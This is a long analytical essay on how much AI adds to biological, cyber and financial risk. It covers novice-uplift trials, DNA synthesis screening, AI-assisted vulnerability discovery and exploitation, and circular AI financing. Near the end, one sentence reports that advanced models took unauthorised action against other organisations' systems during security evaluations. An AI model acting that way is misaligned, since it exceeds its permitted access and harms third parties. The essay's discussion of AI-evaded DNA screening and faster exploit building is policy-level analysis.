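The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 meeting at which one participant complained that the research then shaping policy had come out in 2024 and had tested models created in 2022. This delay is hard to avoid because laboratory trials take months to run and publish. Forecasts are a poor substitute for trials. After seeing the results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7 percent of novices with LLMs to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030, but forecasters had previously expected too much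 of AI in the laboratory and far too little on the written test.

### Why five times the skill gives about twice the risk

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with LLMs and 5 percent without. The median forecast of outbreak risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. A fivefold gain in laboratory success therefore slightly more than doubled the forecast risk.

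An attacker still faces other obstacles after the laboratory, but this usual explanation cannot account for the gap by itself. If one in four successful virus-makers gets past those obstacles, then five times as many virus-makers means five times as many attacks. The obstacles reduce the number of attacks, but they don't shrink the fivefold increase unless the people AI has helped are more likely to fail at them.

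A better explanation is that novices cause only part of the existing risk. If that part is a share s of the total, and AI multiplies it by five and changes nothing else, the total risk becomes (1 − s) + 5s, or 1 + 4s, times what it was before. An increase from 0.3 to 0.7 percent implies that s is about a third. The forecasters also considered a trial in which half of the participants succeeded, ten times the 5 percent, and gave a median risk of 1.3 percent. The same calculation, with ten in place of five, gives an s of 0.37. Both answers fit the idea that roughly a third of the existing risk depends on what novices can do, although the forecasters were not working from this formula.

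The rest would come from trained biologists, states and accidents. This survey's definition of an outbreak includes accidental releases, and teaching novices laboratory skills would hardly change how often professional laboratories leak.

Righetti's model gives a similar result. If people without a PhD become five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and nothing else changes, the annual risk rises from 0.15 to 0.30 percent. The increase is much larger in Righetti's own scenario because the success rate rises elevenfold for science graduates, it also rises for PhDs, and more people try.

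Completing the trial's tasks is also different from making a dangerous virus. The forecasters thought that success in the trial was closely related to being able to build influenza, but less closely related to the risk of an outbreak. A fivefold uplift on a laboratory test therefore does not show a fivefold increase in risk. A trial with novices could also find no uplift while the risk rose, if AI helped experts more than novices.

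### Unscreened DNA

Attackers could exploit weak checks on synthetic DNA long before AI could help them. Companies make DNA to order, and researchers use it for vaccines, diagnostic tests and much else. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that scientists have shown it is feasible to synthesise polio, the 1918 influenza virus and horsepox. In 2006 a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not vetted the order adequately, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*.

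*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes the two parts of screening. The supplier compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and, if there is a match, checks that the customer has a legitimate reason for the order. Many suppliers in an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, have committed to both, but adoption elsewhere remains limited and cost is a major barrier. *Competitive Compliance*, from the US think tank AEI, is more optimistic about cost because free screening tools are now available. Both views may be right, since free software can compare sequences but someone still has to look into the customer.

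Screening by only some suppliers may achieve less than it appears to. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the think tank IFP, estimates that roughly 80 percent of commercial suppliers must screen before the risk falls meaningfully. If that is right, the first suppliers to adopt screening pay for it, but much of the benefit comes only after others adopt it too.

AI could make this weakness worse in two ways. First, many of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that laboratory work was a much bigger barrier than the obstacles outside the laboratory, which include screening, so weak screening would matter more if AI gave more people the skills to exploit it. Second, AI may help attackers design agents that screening does not recognise. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that screening against fixed lists will probably miss AI-generated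 agents over time, and recommends using AI to judge what an ordered sequence would do. AI would then add to the vulnerability as well as supply a trigger, and would also be part of the remedy.

### Who has to screen?

Nucleic acid synthesis screening was voluntary for decades. The US health department issued guidance in 2010 and updated it in 2023, and *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* reported around 2023 that no country legally required suppliers to screen. The Biden administration then made some federal research funding conditional on buying from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that emphasised enforcement and wider coverage. According to AEI, that order already requires companies that sell to federally funded researchers to screen. A rule tied to federal money has much less influence on suppliers whose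 customers don't receive any.

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for a legal requirement to screen nucleic acid synthesis. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists leaders of US companies that make synthetic DNA among the other signatories. The AI companies have an interest in better screening because it would lower their models' marginal risk, but that isn't a reason to oppose it, since screening would also stop attackers who never use AI.

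A law could still leave gaps. One of the letter's signatories argues in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a patchwork of state rules would be easy to get around, and that a regulation without audits or penalties is effectively voluntary. The same problem arises between countries, because suppliers sell across borders. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance, conditions on EU research funding and purchasing, and mandatory EU-wide regulation.

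### After an outbreak starts

Screening cannot stop a natural epidemic, or a leak from a laboratory that had a good reason to hold the virus. Detecting and containing outbreaks works whatever their cause, but experts at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting considered monitoring and incident response underdeveloped. The US government's BioWatch program, which is meant to detect biological attacks on cities early, has struggled with false alarms, often from natural microbes. These alarms undermined trust in the system and complicated rapid response. Responsibility for biological risks is also split among agencies, jurisdictions and private companies.

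AI's share of this danger depends on which epidemics one counts. As reference points for the reviewers, Righetti gave annual chances of about 5 percent for a pandemic on the scale of swine flu, with 100,000 deaths, and 1 percent for one on the scale of COVID-19. Adding the 5 percent to the forecasters' figures for human-caused epidemics gives a total of about 5.3 percent with no assumption about AI, and 6.5 percent if AI raises the human-caused risk to 1.5 percent. In the second case, AI accounts for 80 percent of the human-caused risk but only about 18 percent of the risk from all epidemics this large.

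If better detection and response kept one in ten of these epidemics below 100,000 deaths, whatever their origin, the annual risk would fall by 0.65 percentage points, more than half of the 1.2 points that AI adds in this calculation. The reduction could be smaller for deliberate epidemics, because an attacker might choose a virus that is hard to contain. But nearly four fifths of the total reduction would come from natural epidemics, and that part would remain even if AI added no risk.

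## Does AI create new cyber risk or expose old flaws?

Cyberattacks provide much more data than human-caused epidemics, which are so rare that estimates of AI's share of the risk rest largely on forecasts. Cyberattacks happen every day, and public catalogues list many of the software flaws that attackers use.

An unrepaired security flaw is a vulnerability, and the attack that uses it is a trigger. Software had many flaws before AI could look for them. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines of code, and a tenth or a hundredth of that after thorough review. Only some bugs weaken security, and attackers can use only some of those, but large programs have millions of lines, so they can still contain many usable flaws.

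AI can change how many flaws exist, how fast people find them and how long repairs take. It adds flaws when it writes faulty code, and AI products are new targets with flaws of their own. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck identified 495 flaws that attackers exploited in the first half of 2026, almost 6 percent of them in AI products. Most of the argument, however, is about flaws that were already there.

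Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program contains a flaw nobody knows about. Attackers find such flaws at a rate of 0.02 a year and defenders at 0.04, while programmers retire or rewrite the faulty code at 0.05. Ablon and Bogart found that some real flaws disappeared in this last way, without anyone noticing them. These rates determine the chance that each event comes first, as in the earlier race between catastrophe and repair.

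| What happens first | Without AI | AI makes both searches ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers find the flaw | 18% | 31% |
| Defenders find the flaw | 36% | 62% |
| The code goes out of use | 45% | 8% |

In this example, AI makes attackers and defenders search ten times faster, but attackers find flaws first more often than before because some of those flaws would otherwise have vanished unnoticed. AI's attributable fraction is 41 percent of the flaws that attackers find first. They would have found the other 59 percent anyway, but usually years later. AI therefore brings some harm forward and creates some that would never have happened. To bring the attackers' chance of finding a flaw first back down to about 19 percent, AI would have to make the defenders' search twenty times faster instead of ten.

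Defenders who find a flaw first still have to repair it. If the repair takes six months, the chance that attackers find the flaw in the meantime rises from 1 percent without AI to 9.5 percent with it. To bring the chance back to 1 percent, defenders would have to finish the repair in 18 days.

### Would someone else have found it?

For a single flaw, AI's contribution depends on who else would have found it, and when. Ablon and Bogart had rare access to a private collection of more than 200 exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) from 2002 to 2016. All were for "zero-day" flaws, which have no public fix. Outsiders had found and disclosed 0.87 percent of a typical stockpile after 90 days, about 5.7 percent after a year, and 40 percent over the whole 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average, though a quarter lasted less than about 18 months.

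Those numbers suggest that an AI system that found one of these flaws would usually have been years ahead of the public. But they probably understate how often two parties find the same flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that the dataset is small and possibly unusual, and that it measures how often flaws became public. It therefore leaves out rivals who found the same flaw and kept quiet. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a rediscovery rate of 12.7 percent in a different dataset, with 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser and 21.9 percent for Android.

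Ablon and Bogart offered two explanations for the small overlap, and both may be true. Flaws may be so plentiful that two searchers seldom find the same one, or so hard to find that few people find any. If they are plentiful, fixing one does little to stop an attacker, who can use another. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* argues that flaws only seemed scarce because people searched slowly. It reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that came out before Mythos, filed 112 unique bug reports on the Firefox browser in two weeks, even though Firefox had been through decades of security review. HackerOne sells security testing, so it has an interest in the conclusion. In an older Cambridge dissertation, Ozment found evidence that the rate of discovery in the OpenBSD operating system was falling over time, which suggests that persistent work on one program can reduce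 the number of flaws left in it.

More recently, some people who maintain widely used software have said that separate groups are finding the same flaws. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, Greg KH (2026) wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaw in the Linux kernel within the few days it took to merge a fix. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, had described the same pattern among groups using language models. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs were reported by more than one person. Another participant, ROI AI (2026), had seen little evidence of duplicates, having reported about a dozen flaws to one large project without hearing that any was a duplicate.

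Bagnall's "maybe a third" is an impression of the reports reaching one project, while RAND's 5.7 percent is the share of a secret stockpile that became public in a year. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that rediscovery has risen sixfold. Still, several maintainers noticed the change independently, and within days rather than years.

How much AI contributed to finding a flaw depends heavily on whether the comparison removes one model or all of them. If five groups using five AI models find the same flaw in the same week, removing one model changes almost nothing, but removing all five might leave the flaw hidden for another seven years. Duplicate reports are therefore good evidence that a single model adds little, but they are not evidence that people would have found the flaw without AI.

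Whether AI finds a flaw also depends on the software around the model. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test on an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses. One automated AI tool missed it after almost 12 hours, and frontier models found it inconsistently. A model running on a local computer found it every time, because the software around it made it go through the code file by file. Judging whether an attacker would have found a flaw without the best model therefore also requires considering what other models could find with a file-by-file search.

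### Mythos and the money spent on searching

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to selected organisations, which would use it to secure their own software under Project Glasswing. The model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that earlier models already had sophisticated cyber skills throughout 2025.

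Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. The evidence of improvement is clear for exploitation. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months). *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, also reports significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

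The seven-month figure is useful because it is close to a counterfactual. If progress had only followed the trend, a model this good at exploitation would have appeared around November 2026. Keeping Mythos Preview away from attackers therefore gave defenders some months, and the value of those months depends on how many flaws they repaired in that time.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded flaws rated high or critical was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and a company that suddenly spends several times as much on searching would find more flaws even with last year's model. Separating the effect of the new model from that of the extra spending would require comparing old and new models on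 the same code with the same budget.

The closest thing to such a comparison comes from curl, a heavily audited code library that several AI scanners had reportedly already checked. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this to mean that AI was already very good at finding flaws. It could equally mean that curl had few flaws left, so even a much better tool would have found little. The startup AISLE also claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than locating it in a large program.

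Epoch AI credits the model with fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws are serious. That matters because people have to check each report. The browser maker Mozilla rated the model as good as elite security researchers but said it had found no entirely new classes of flaw. This fits the idea that AI is mostly exposing familiar kinds of weakness.

### Less time for repair

Ablon and Bogart found that skilled people took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. An organisation that installed fixes within three weeks could therefore stay ahead of many attackers, even though a published fix shows them where to look. Bagnall warns that language models make it easier to build an exploit from a fix or an announcement. If they cut the work from weeks to hours, much of that time disappears, and putting off updates becomes more dangerous even for organisations that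 delay no longer than before.

Software providers now have less time to patch flaws before attackers exploit them. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, an International Monetary Fund article by Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), reports that providers had almost no time in more than 70 percent of cases so far in 2026. In 2021 the share was less than half as large, and providers usually had nearly ten months to produce a fix. Vamvakidis and Wu say that frontier AI could speed up both attack and defence, but they don't attribute the change to AI. Some of the change may have happened before AI could write useful exploits, and a comparison of two years cannot show how much.

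VulnCheck instead measured the average time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation, which fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The 80-day average is compatible with the earlier figure. If attackers exploited 70 percent of flaws immediately and took about nine months to exploit the rest, the average would be roughly 80 days.

VulnCheck also identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help in that half-year. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for all flaws. These figures track whether AI helped find a flaw but omit whether attackers used AI to exploit it, so they don't establish CyberScoop's headline claim that the threat level had not changed. For example, the 14 would not include a flaw that a person found in 2019 and an attacker later exploited using AI. The large AI search programmes also started only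 in April and May.

Defenders have far more to repair. Microsoft's monthly update fixed a record 206 flaws in June 2026 and 622 in July. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that Project Glasswing had produced more than 23,000 findings but only 126 entries in the public catalogue of flaws. Some of the findings are probably trivial, mistaken or still awaiting publication, so the gap doesn't show how many flaws remain open, but it suggests that finding flaws is no longer the slow part. A rushed update can also cause an outage.

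An episode in October 2026 shows how finding flaws for defensive purposes can create danger. The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026) that security researchers had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, during audits with OpenAI and Google models. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, but news of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would outpace the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

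AI did not put those flaws into PHP, but it helped set off the emergency by revealing them. The same discovery allowed website owners to remove them. If the researchers had not used AI, the sites would have stayed online that week with both flaws in place, and a criminal might have found them first. A full account of AI's effect would include both that possibility and the risk to sites whose owners were slow to install the fix.

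### A weakness in the mathematics

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says they made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods and saw no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and concerned with algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026).

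A mathematical weakness exists from the time its algorithm is designed, so this one predates the AI that found it, though AI changed who knows about it. An intelligence agency may have found it years ago and kept it secret, or people working without AI might never have found it. If the two companies found the same weaknesses, that would be another sign that others with similar models will soon find them too, and that one company keeping them secret offers little protection.

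The repair is much slower than a software update, because everyone who exchanges protected data has to move to a new algorithm. Governments and companies were already adopting "post-quantum" standards, which should resist future quantum computers, and the two AI companies say that the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. Both companies have brought forward their own switch to the first half of 2027. The same repair therefore deals with two triggers, and organisations that started early because of quantum computers are now better protected against a danger they had not foreseen.

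### Nine attacks and their estimated cost

Individual flaws and episodes do not show how much AI adds to the total damage from cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the study of nine kinds of attack that the organisation SaferAI led in 2025, tries to estimate that. For each kind, it multiplies four factors to get the expected loss per year:

expected loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

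In the scenario where criminals hold a small company's data to ransom, the baseline without AI is ten groups that each make 200 attempts a year. Of these attempts, 6.4 percent succeed, and each success costs about $0.8 million, for a total of $102 million a year. Even this baseline is uncertain, because attackers publish little and victims often keep quiet. One security company's figure for the average ransom payment was about four times another's.

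The next step is to estimate each factor again for attackers with full access to the best AI of late 2025.

| Attacker | Attack | Expected loss with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Redirecting invoice payments through fake emails | Higher (the largest rise) |
| One to three criminals | Stealing data for extortion | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Stealing and selling login details | Higher |
| Criminal syndicate | Overloading a company's online services | Higher |
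| Criminal syndicate | Ransom attack on a small company | Higher |
| Criminal syndicate | Ransom attack on a large company | Lower |
| State-level institution | Sabotage of a smaller utility | Higher |
| State-level institution | Sabotage of a large utility | Higher |
| Most capable states | Espionage | Lower |

Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine scenarios, the ransom attack on a small company. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* puts the work for that scenario at eight weeks and $10,000. For the other eight, the estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model that SaferAI prompted to answer as five different security experts. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

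SaferAI compared estimates from human experts and a language model on the one scenario that both covered. The language model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. Three of the four factors in the risk model are quantities, and the factors are multiplied together, so halving all three would cut the result to an eighth. The human experts' estimate of AI's effect on total losses was in places more than ten times the language model's. The other eight scenarios, which used only the language model's estimates, may therefore understate the increase by a wide margin, although the human experts could be wrong instead.

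The two falls in the table are also doubtful. The language model's output attributed them to AI tools sometimes misleading skilled attackers and slowing them down, which is plausible for the systems of 2025. But its ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers an average by itself. SaferAI calculates a quantity's average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. A range from 5 to 100 with a most likely value of 10 has an average of about 24. If the range narrows to between 8 and 12, the average drops to 10, although the most likely value hasn't changed.

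The results are so uncertain that their direction is more informative than their size. For the ransom attack on a small company, where the attackers use late-2025 AI, the language model's estimates give a 90 percent range of about $9 million to $1.7 billion in losses a year. The AI in the study is also out of date. SaferAI estimated significantly higher losses for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in two sets of hacking tests. Epoch AI notes that by April 2026, Mythos Preview had essentially reached the top of one of the two.

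SaferAI used Shapley values to divide AI's effect among the four factors. Because the factors multiply, it worked with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, so the order in which factors are removed doesn't matter. If AI doubled the number of attackers, raised attempts by half, tripled the chance of success and raised the damage by a fifth, losses would be 10.8 times as high. The four factors would account for 29, 17, 46 and 8 percent of AI's effect, respectively.

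No single factor was the main driver across the nine scenarios. The most important factor in one scenario could be insignificant in another, and the number of attempts was never the largest factor. A safeguard that only limited how many attacks each criminal could launch would therefore miss most of AI's effect. But some factors received negative shares partly because of the same narrow ranges, and eight of the nine divisions of the effect among factors rest on the language model's judgement.

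These shares also don't show how much of the risk comes from AI and how much from old flaws. The study includes a company's defences in the chance that an attack succeeds, rather than separating them out, and holds them constant while attackers improve. A reader of the SaferAI post objected that profitable attacks would attract more attackers, while heavy losses would push companies to protect themselves. SaferAI agreed that leaving out these responses was probably the model's biggest drawback. It also had not yet checked the model against real incidents.

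Most of the nine scenarios describe ordinary crime, where losses build up over many attacks. A worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, could do catastrophic damage in a single event. In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, cybersecurity experts and forecasters estimated the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they supposed that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to build elite exploits, which gives that ability an attributable fraction of about two thirds. The survey was a small pilot from 2025, before Mythos, and it is unclear whether that many attackers can now build elite exploits, since they also need access to a model that will help. A worm that spreads through a flaw also needs many machines with that flaw unrepaired, so installing updates promptly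 could prevent much of the same damage.

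## Could AI set off a financial crisis, and what would make it severe?

AI could set off a financial crisis in three ways. Attackers could use AI to help them disrupt a payment system or cloud provider. The price of AI-related assets could fall sharply, reducing the value of the shares and debts of companies that build AI and its data centres. Or AI trading systems could all react to the same news by selling at once. Other events could do similar damage through the same weaknesses.

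| AI trigger | Weakness it would act on | Other triggers that could do the same |
|---|---|---|
| AI profits disappoint, and AI-related assets fall in price | Borrowed money, concentrated holdings, and AI companies that finance one another | A jump in government bond yields; a long war that slows investment |
| AI trading systems sell together | Too few buyers at short notice | One very large sale; hedge funds that all cut their borrowing |
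| An AI-assisted attack stops a payment system or cloud provider | Many banks' dependence on the same few providers | A faulty software update; skilled hackers without AI |

In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) named three main risks to global markets: an AI-driven correction, a sharper rise in government bond yields (the interest rates at which governments borrow), and cyberattacks. Vamvakidis and Wu, who summarised the assessment for the IMF, wrote that underlying vulnerabilities could determine how much damage each one does.

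### Companies that finance their own customers

Much of the worry about AI assets concerns "circular" deals, in which a company funds its own customer. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of an AI company's shares, and the AI company promises to buy $15 billion of chips. If the AI company runs into trouble, the chip maker's shares in it lose value and the promised sales may never come. Anyone who lent money because they expected those sales then holds riskier debt. *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) reports that Wu warned of a "triple whammy" from such deals.

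The IMF reviewed 14 of these transactions since 2023. They involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for commitments of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. That is nearly $1.50 of promised revenue for every dollar of funding, and receiving it depends on the AI companies' ability to pay.

The debt in those deals is of the same order of magnitude as the subprime mortgage debt outstanding in 2007. But a large loss doesn't always do much wider damage, as the dot-com crash showed.

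Another large loss, in November 2026, had little wider effect. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology firms, lost more than $4 trillion in market value in a single week, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Some hedge funds were reducing their borrowing, which made the price moves larger, but the Bank of England saw only limited effects on other markets, and prices partly recovered. This was a fairly mild test, though, because it mainly hit shareholders, who can usually absorb a loss if they haven't borrowed, and was too short to show whether AI companies could keep paying their debts through a long slump.

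The severity of a long slump would depend largely on how far the losses reached the banks. American banks increased their loans to nonbank financial firms, such as hedge funds and private credit funds, by 18 percent in 2026, and their exposure to private equity and private credit by 30 percent. These figures come from the IMF's full report, as quoted in World Socialist Web Site's *IMF report details a financial system with rising risks and vulnerabilities* (2026). The IMF judged that the exposures "do not appear to pose systemic risks on their own" but could cause meaningful losses under severe stress.

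Some of these funds have also promised to lend to companies on demand. When credit tightens, many companies may ask for the money at once, just as the funds run short of cash, leaving the funds with less to lend to anyone else. Pension funds and insurers increasingly rely on the same asset managers, which makes them more likely to sell at the same time.

Households are financially stronger than they were before the 2007–09 crisis. Hou (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that the IMF found household debt burdens have fallen in recent years while net worth has risen. A fall in share prices could still reduce household spending, but the IMF considers households an unlikely source of a wider crisis.

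### What the 22 percent measures

The IMF's stress test estimates how much capital banks would have left after a set of bad events. Global banks as a group passed, but banks with 22 percent of global banking assets fell below the regulatory limits, up from 18 percent a year earlier.

The 22 percent can't be attributed to AI alone because, according to Hou, the scenario combined an AI-led correction with an energy price shock, higher inflation and higher bond yields. The rise from 18 percent doesn't isolate AI's effect either, because a harsher scenario can change the results from year to year, as can weaker banks.

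Even if each shock's share of the 22 percent were calculated correctly, the shares might not sum to 22 percent. Suppose a bank has capital worth 10 percent of its assets and must keep at least 7 percent. Higher yields reduce its capital by two percentage points, and an AI correction reduces it by another two. Either shock alone would leave the bank with 8 percent, but both together leave it with 6. Removing either one would keep the bank above the minimum, so each has an attributable fraction of 100 percent. To find out how many banks are in this position, the IMF would have to rerun the scenario twice, once without the AI correction and once without the rise in yields.

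### Two more warnings

The Bank of England puts more emphasis on how AI finance connects markets that used to be more separate. In the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, its Financial Policy Committee described this finance as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The committee thought it increasingly likely that stress in one area would spread to another, and that several vulnerabilities would cause trouble at the same time.

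The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies, or "hyperscalers", to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's total and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. It puts their debts and other commitments at more than $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) says this total includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, so it is much larger than what the companies have borrowed. Companies pay out on a guarantee only when something has gone wrong, so some of these costs would arrive at the worst time.

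Many of the arrangements use special purpose vehicles, which are separate companies set up to hold a project's assets and debts. That makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a hyperscaler could meet all its obligations.

In August, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries created after the 2008 crisis, had issued its own warning that markets were vulnerable to a disorderly correction (Bailey, 2026, *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*). But its chair, Andrew Bailey, called the cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern", according to Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*.

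All three institutions worry about leverage and links between firms. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, partly because Bailey is also governor of the Bank of England. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) reports that the FSB's letter also addresses the trigger, recommending that authorities coordinate on the safe release of frontier models. The FSB also wants them to improve recovery when several institutions stop operating at the same time.

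### An outage that becomes a run

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Canadian regulators used the outage as a case study of dependence on a few providers, and Randall cites their figure of about $5.4 billion in losses. That is roughly a thousandth of what Nasdaq companies lost in a week of November 2026, and no financial crisis followed.

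An outage would probably become a crisis only if it made people doubt that their money was safe. If a bank's customers can't make payments for an afternoon, the bank is embarrassed. If the outage lasts for days, or balances are wrong when it ends, customers may withdraw their money as soon as they can, and so may customers of other banks on the same system.

Deliberate attacks are more dangerous than accidents in this respect, because an attacker can choose a bad moment, corrupt records and strike again after the repair. Skilled hackers could do all of this without AI, but Bailey worries that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and cost of such attacks enough to undermine confidence across the whole system. The attacker may also be an AI model rather than a person. Martin reports that advanced models took unauthorised action against other organisations' systems during security evaluations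 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute.

Relying on several providers would limit the damage from accidents and attacks. The Bank of England also wants the financial system to avoid depending too heavily on a single cloud provider, according to CFi.CN's *英国央行警示AI借贷激增加剧全球金融风险* (2026), a Chinese news brief on the Bank's November report.

### Machines that sell together

The danger from AI trading comes mainly from funds using similar models. Suppose ten funds each sell on one bad-news day in ten. If they decide independently, the chance that eight or more sell on the same bad-news day is about 1 in 2.7 million. If all ten follow the same AI model, they all sell on one such day in ten. The average number of sellers is one in both cases, so a supervisor who looked only at average selling would see no difference.

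There is little evidence that AI is already having this effect. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2024* (2024) lists faster and more volatile markets under stress among the possible risks of AI, and deeper liquidity and better risk management among the possible benefits. People can also make similar trades to one another without AI. Many hedge funds borrow to pursue similar strategies in several countries' government bonds, and the Bank of England's contacts suggest that funds cutting their borrowing contributed to a rise in French yields in 2026.

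The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 is the best-known example of automated selling and shows how hard it can be to settle on one cause. US share indices were already down about 4 percent that afternoon, amid worries about Greek government debt, when they fell another 5 or 6 percent in minutes. Most prices had recovered by about 3 p.m. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, investigated the crash and reported on it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

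They traced it to a mutual fund company that was selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its computer program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. Meanwhile, buyers withdrew until outstanding orders to buy these contracts were worth about $58 million, less than 1 percent of that morning's level.

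People blamed the flash crash on the large sale, the automated trading and the shortage of buyers. The sale can't have been enough by itself, because the same company had earlier sold as many contracts over more than five hours, partly by hand, without causing a crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. Their behaviour therefore looks more like a standing vulnerability than a trigger. In 2015 US prosecutors named another possible cause, a trader in London who had placed large sell orders that he planned to cancel.

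The price of the futures contracts stopped falling after the exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. The pause would have helped whichever explanation was right.

The flash crash did not become a financial crisis, since prices recovered the same afternoon and no large bank failed. AI trading systems could probably do lasting harm only if they sold when many investors were heavily in debt, because those investors might be forced to sell before prices recovered. These systems are therefore more likely to amplify a crisis that something else started than to cause one alone.

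### Why supervisors watch the weaknesses

Adrian, Covitz and Liang (2013), in *Financial Stability Monitoring*, set out a programme for tracking vulnerabilities, which they separate from shocks, as Bernanke did. They concentrate on five:

- leverage
- maturity transformation, which means paying for long-term assets with short-term loans
- interconnectedness
- complexity
- the pricing of risk, because prices have further to fall when investors have been accepting little reward for taking risks.

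Adrian and colleagues called shocks "difficult to predict" in the original version of their paper and difficult to prevent in the 2014 revision. A fall in AI shares is both. An AI-assisted cyberattack is also hard to predict, but a developer can make one less likely by withholding a dangerous model. This works only while attackers have no good substitute, and the Bank of England warns that open-weight models could give them a cheap one.

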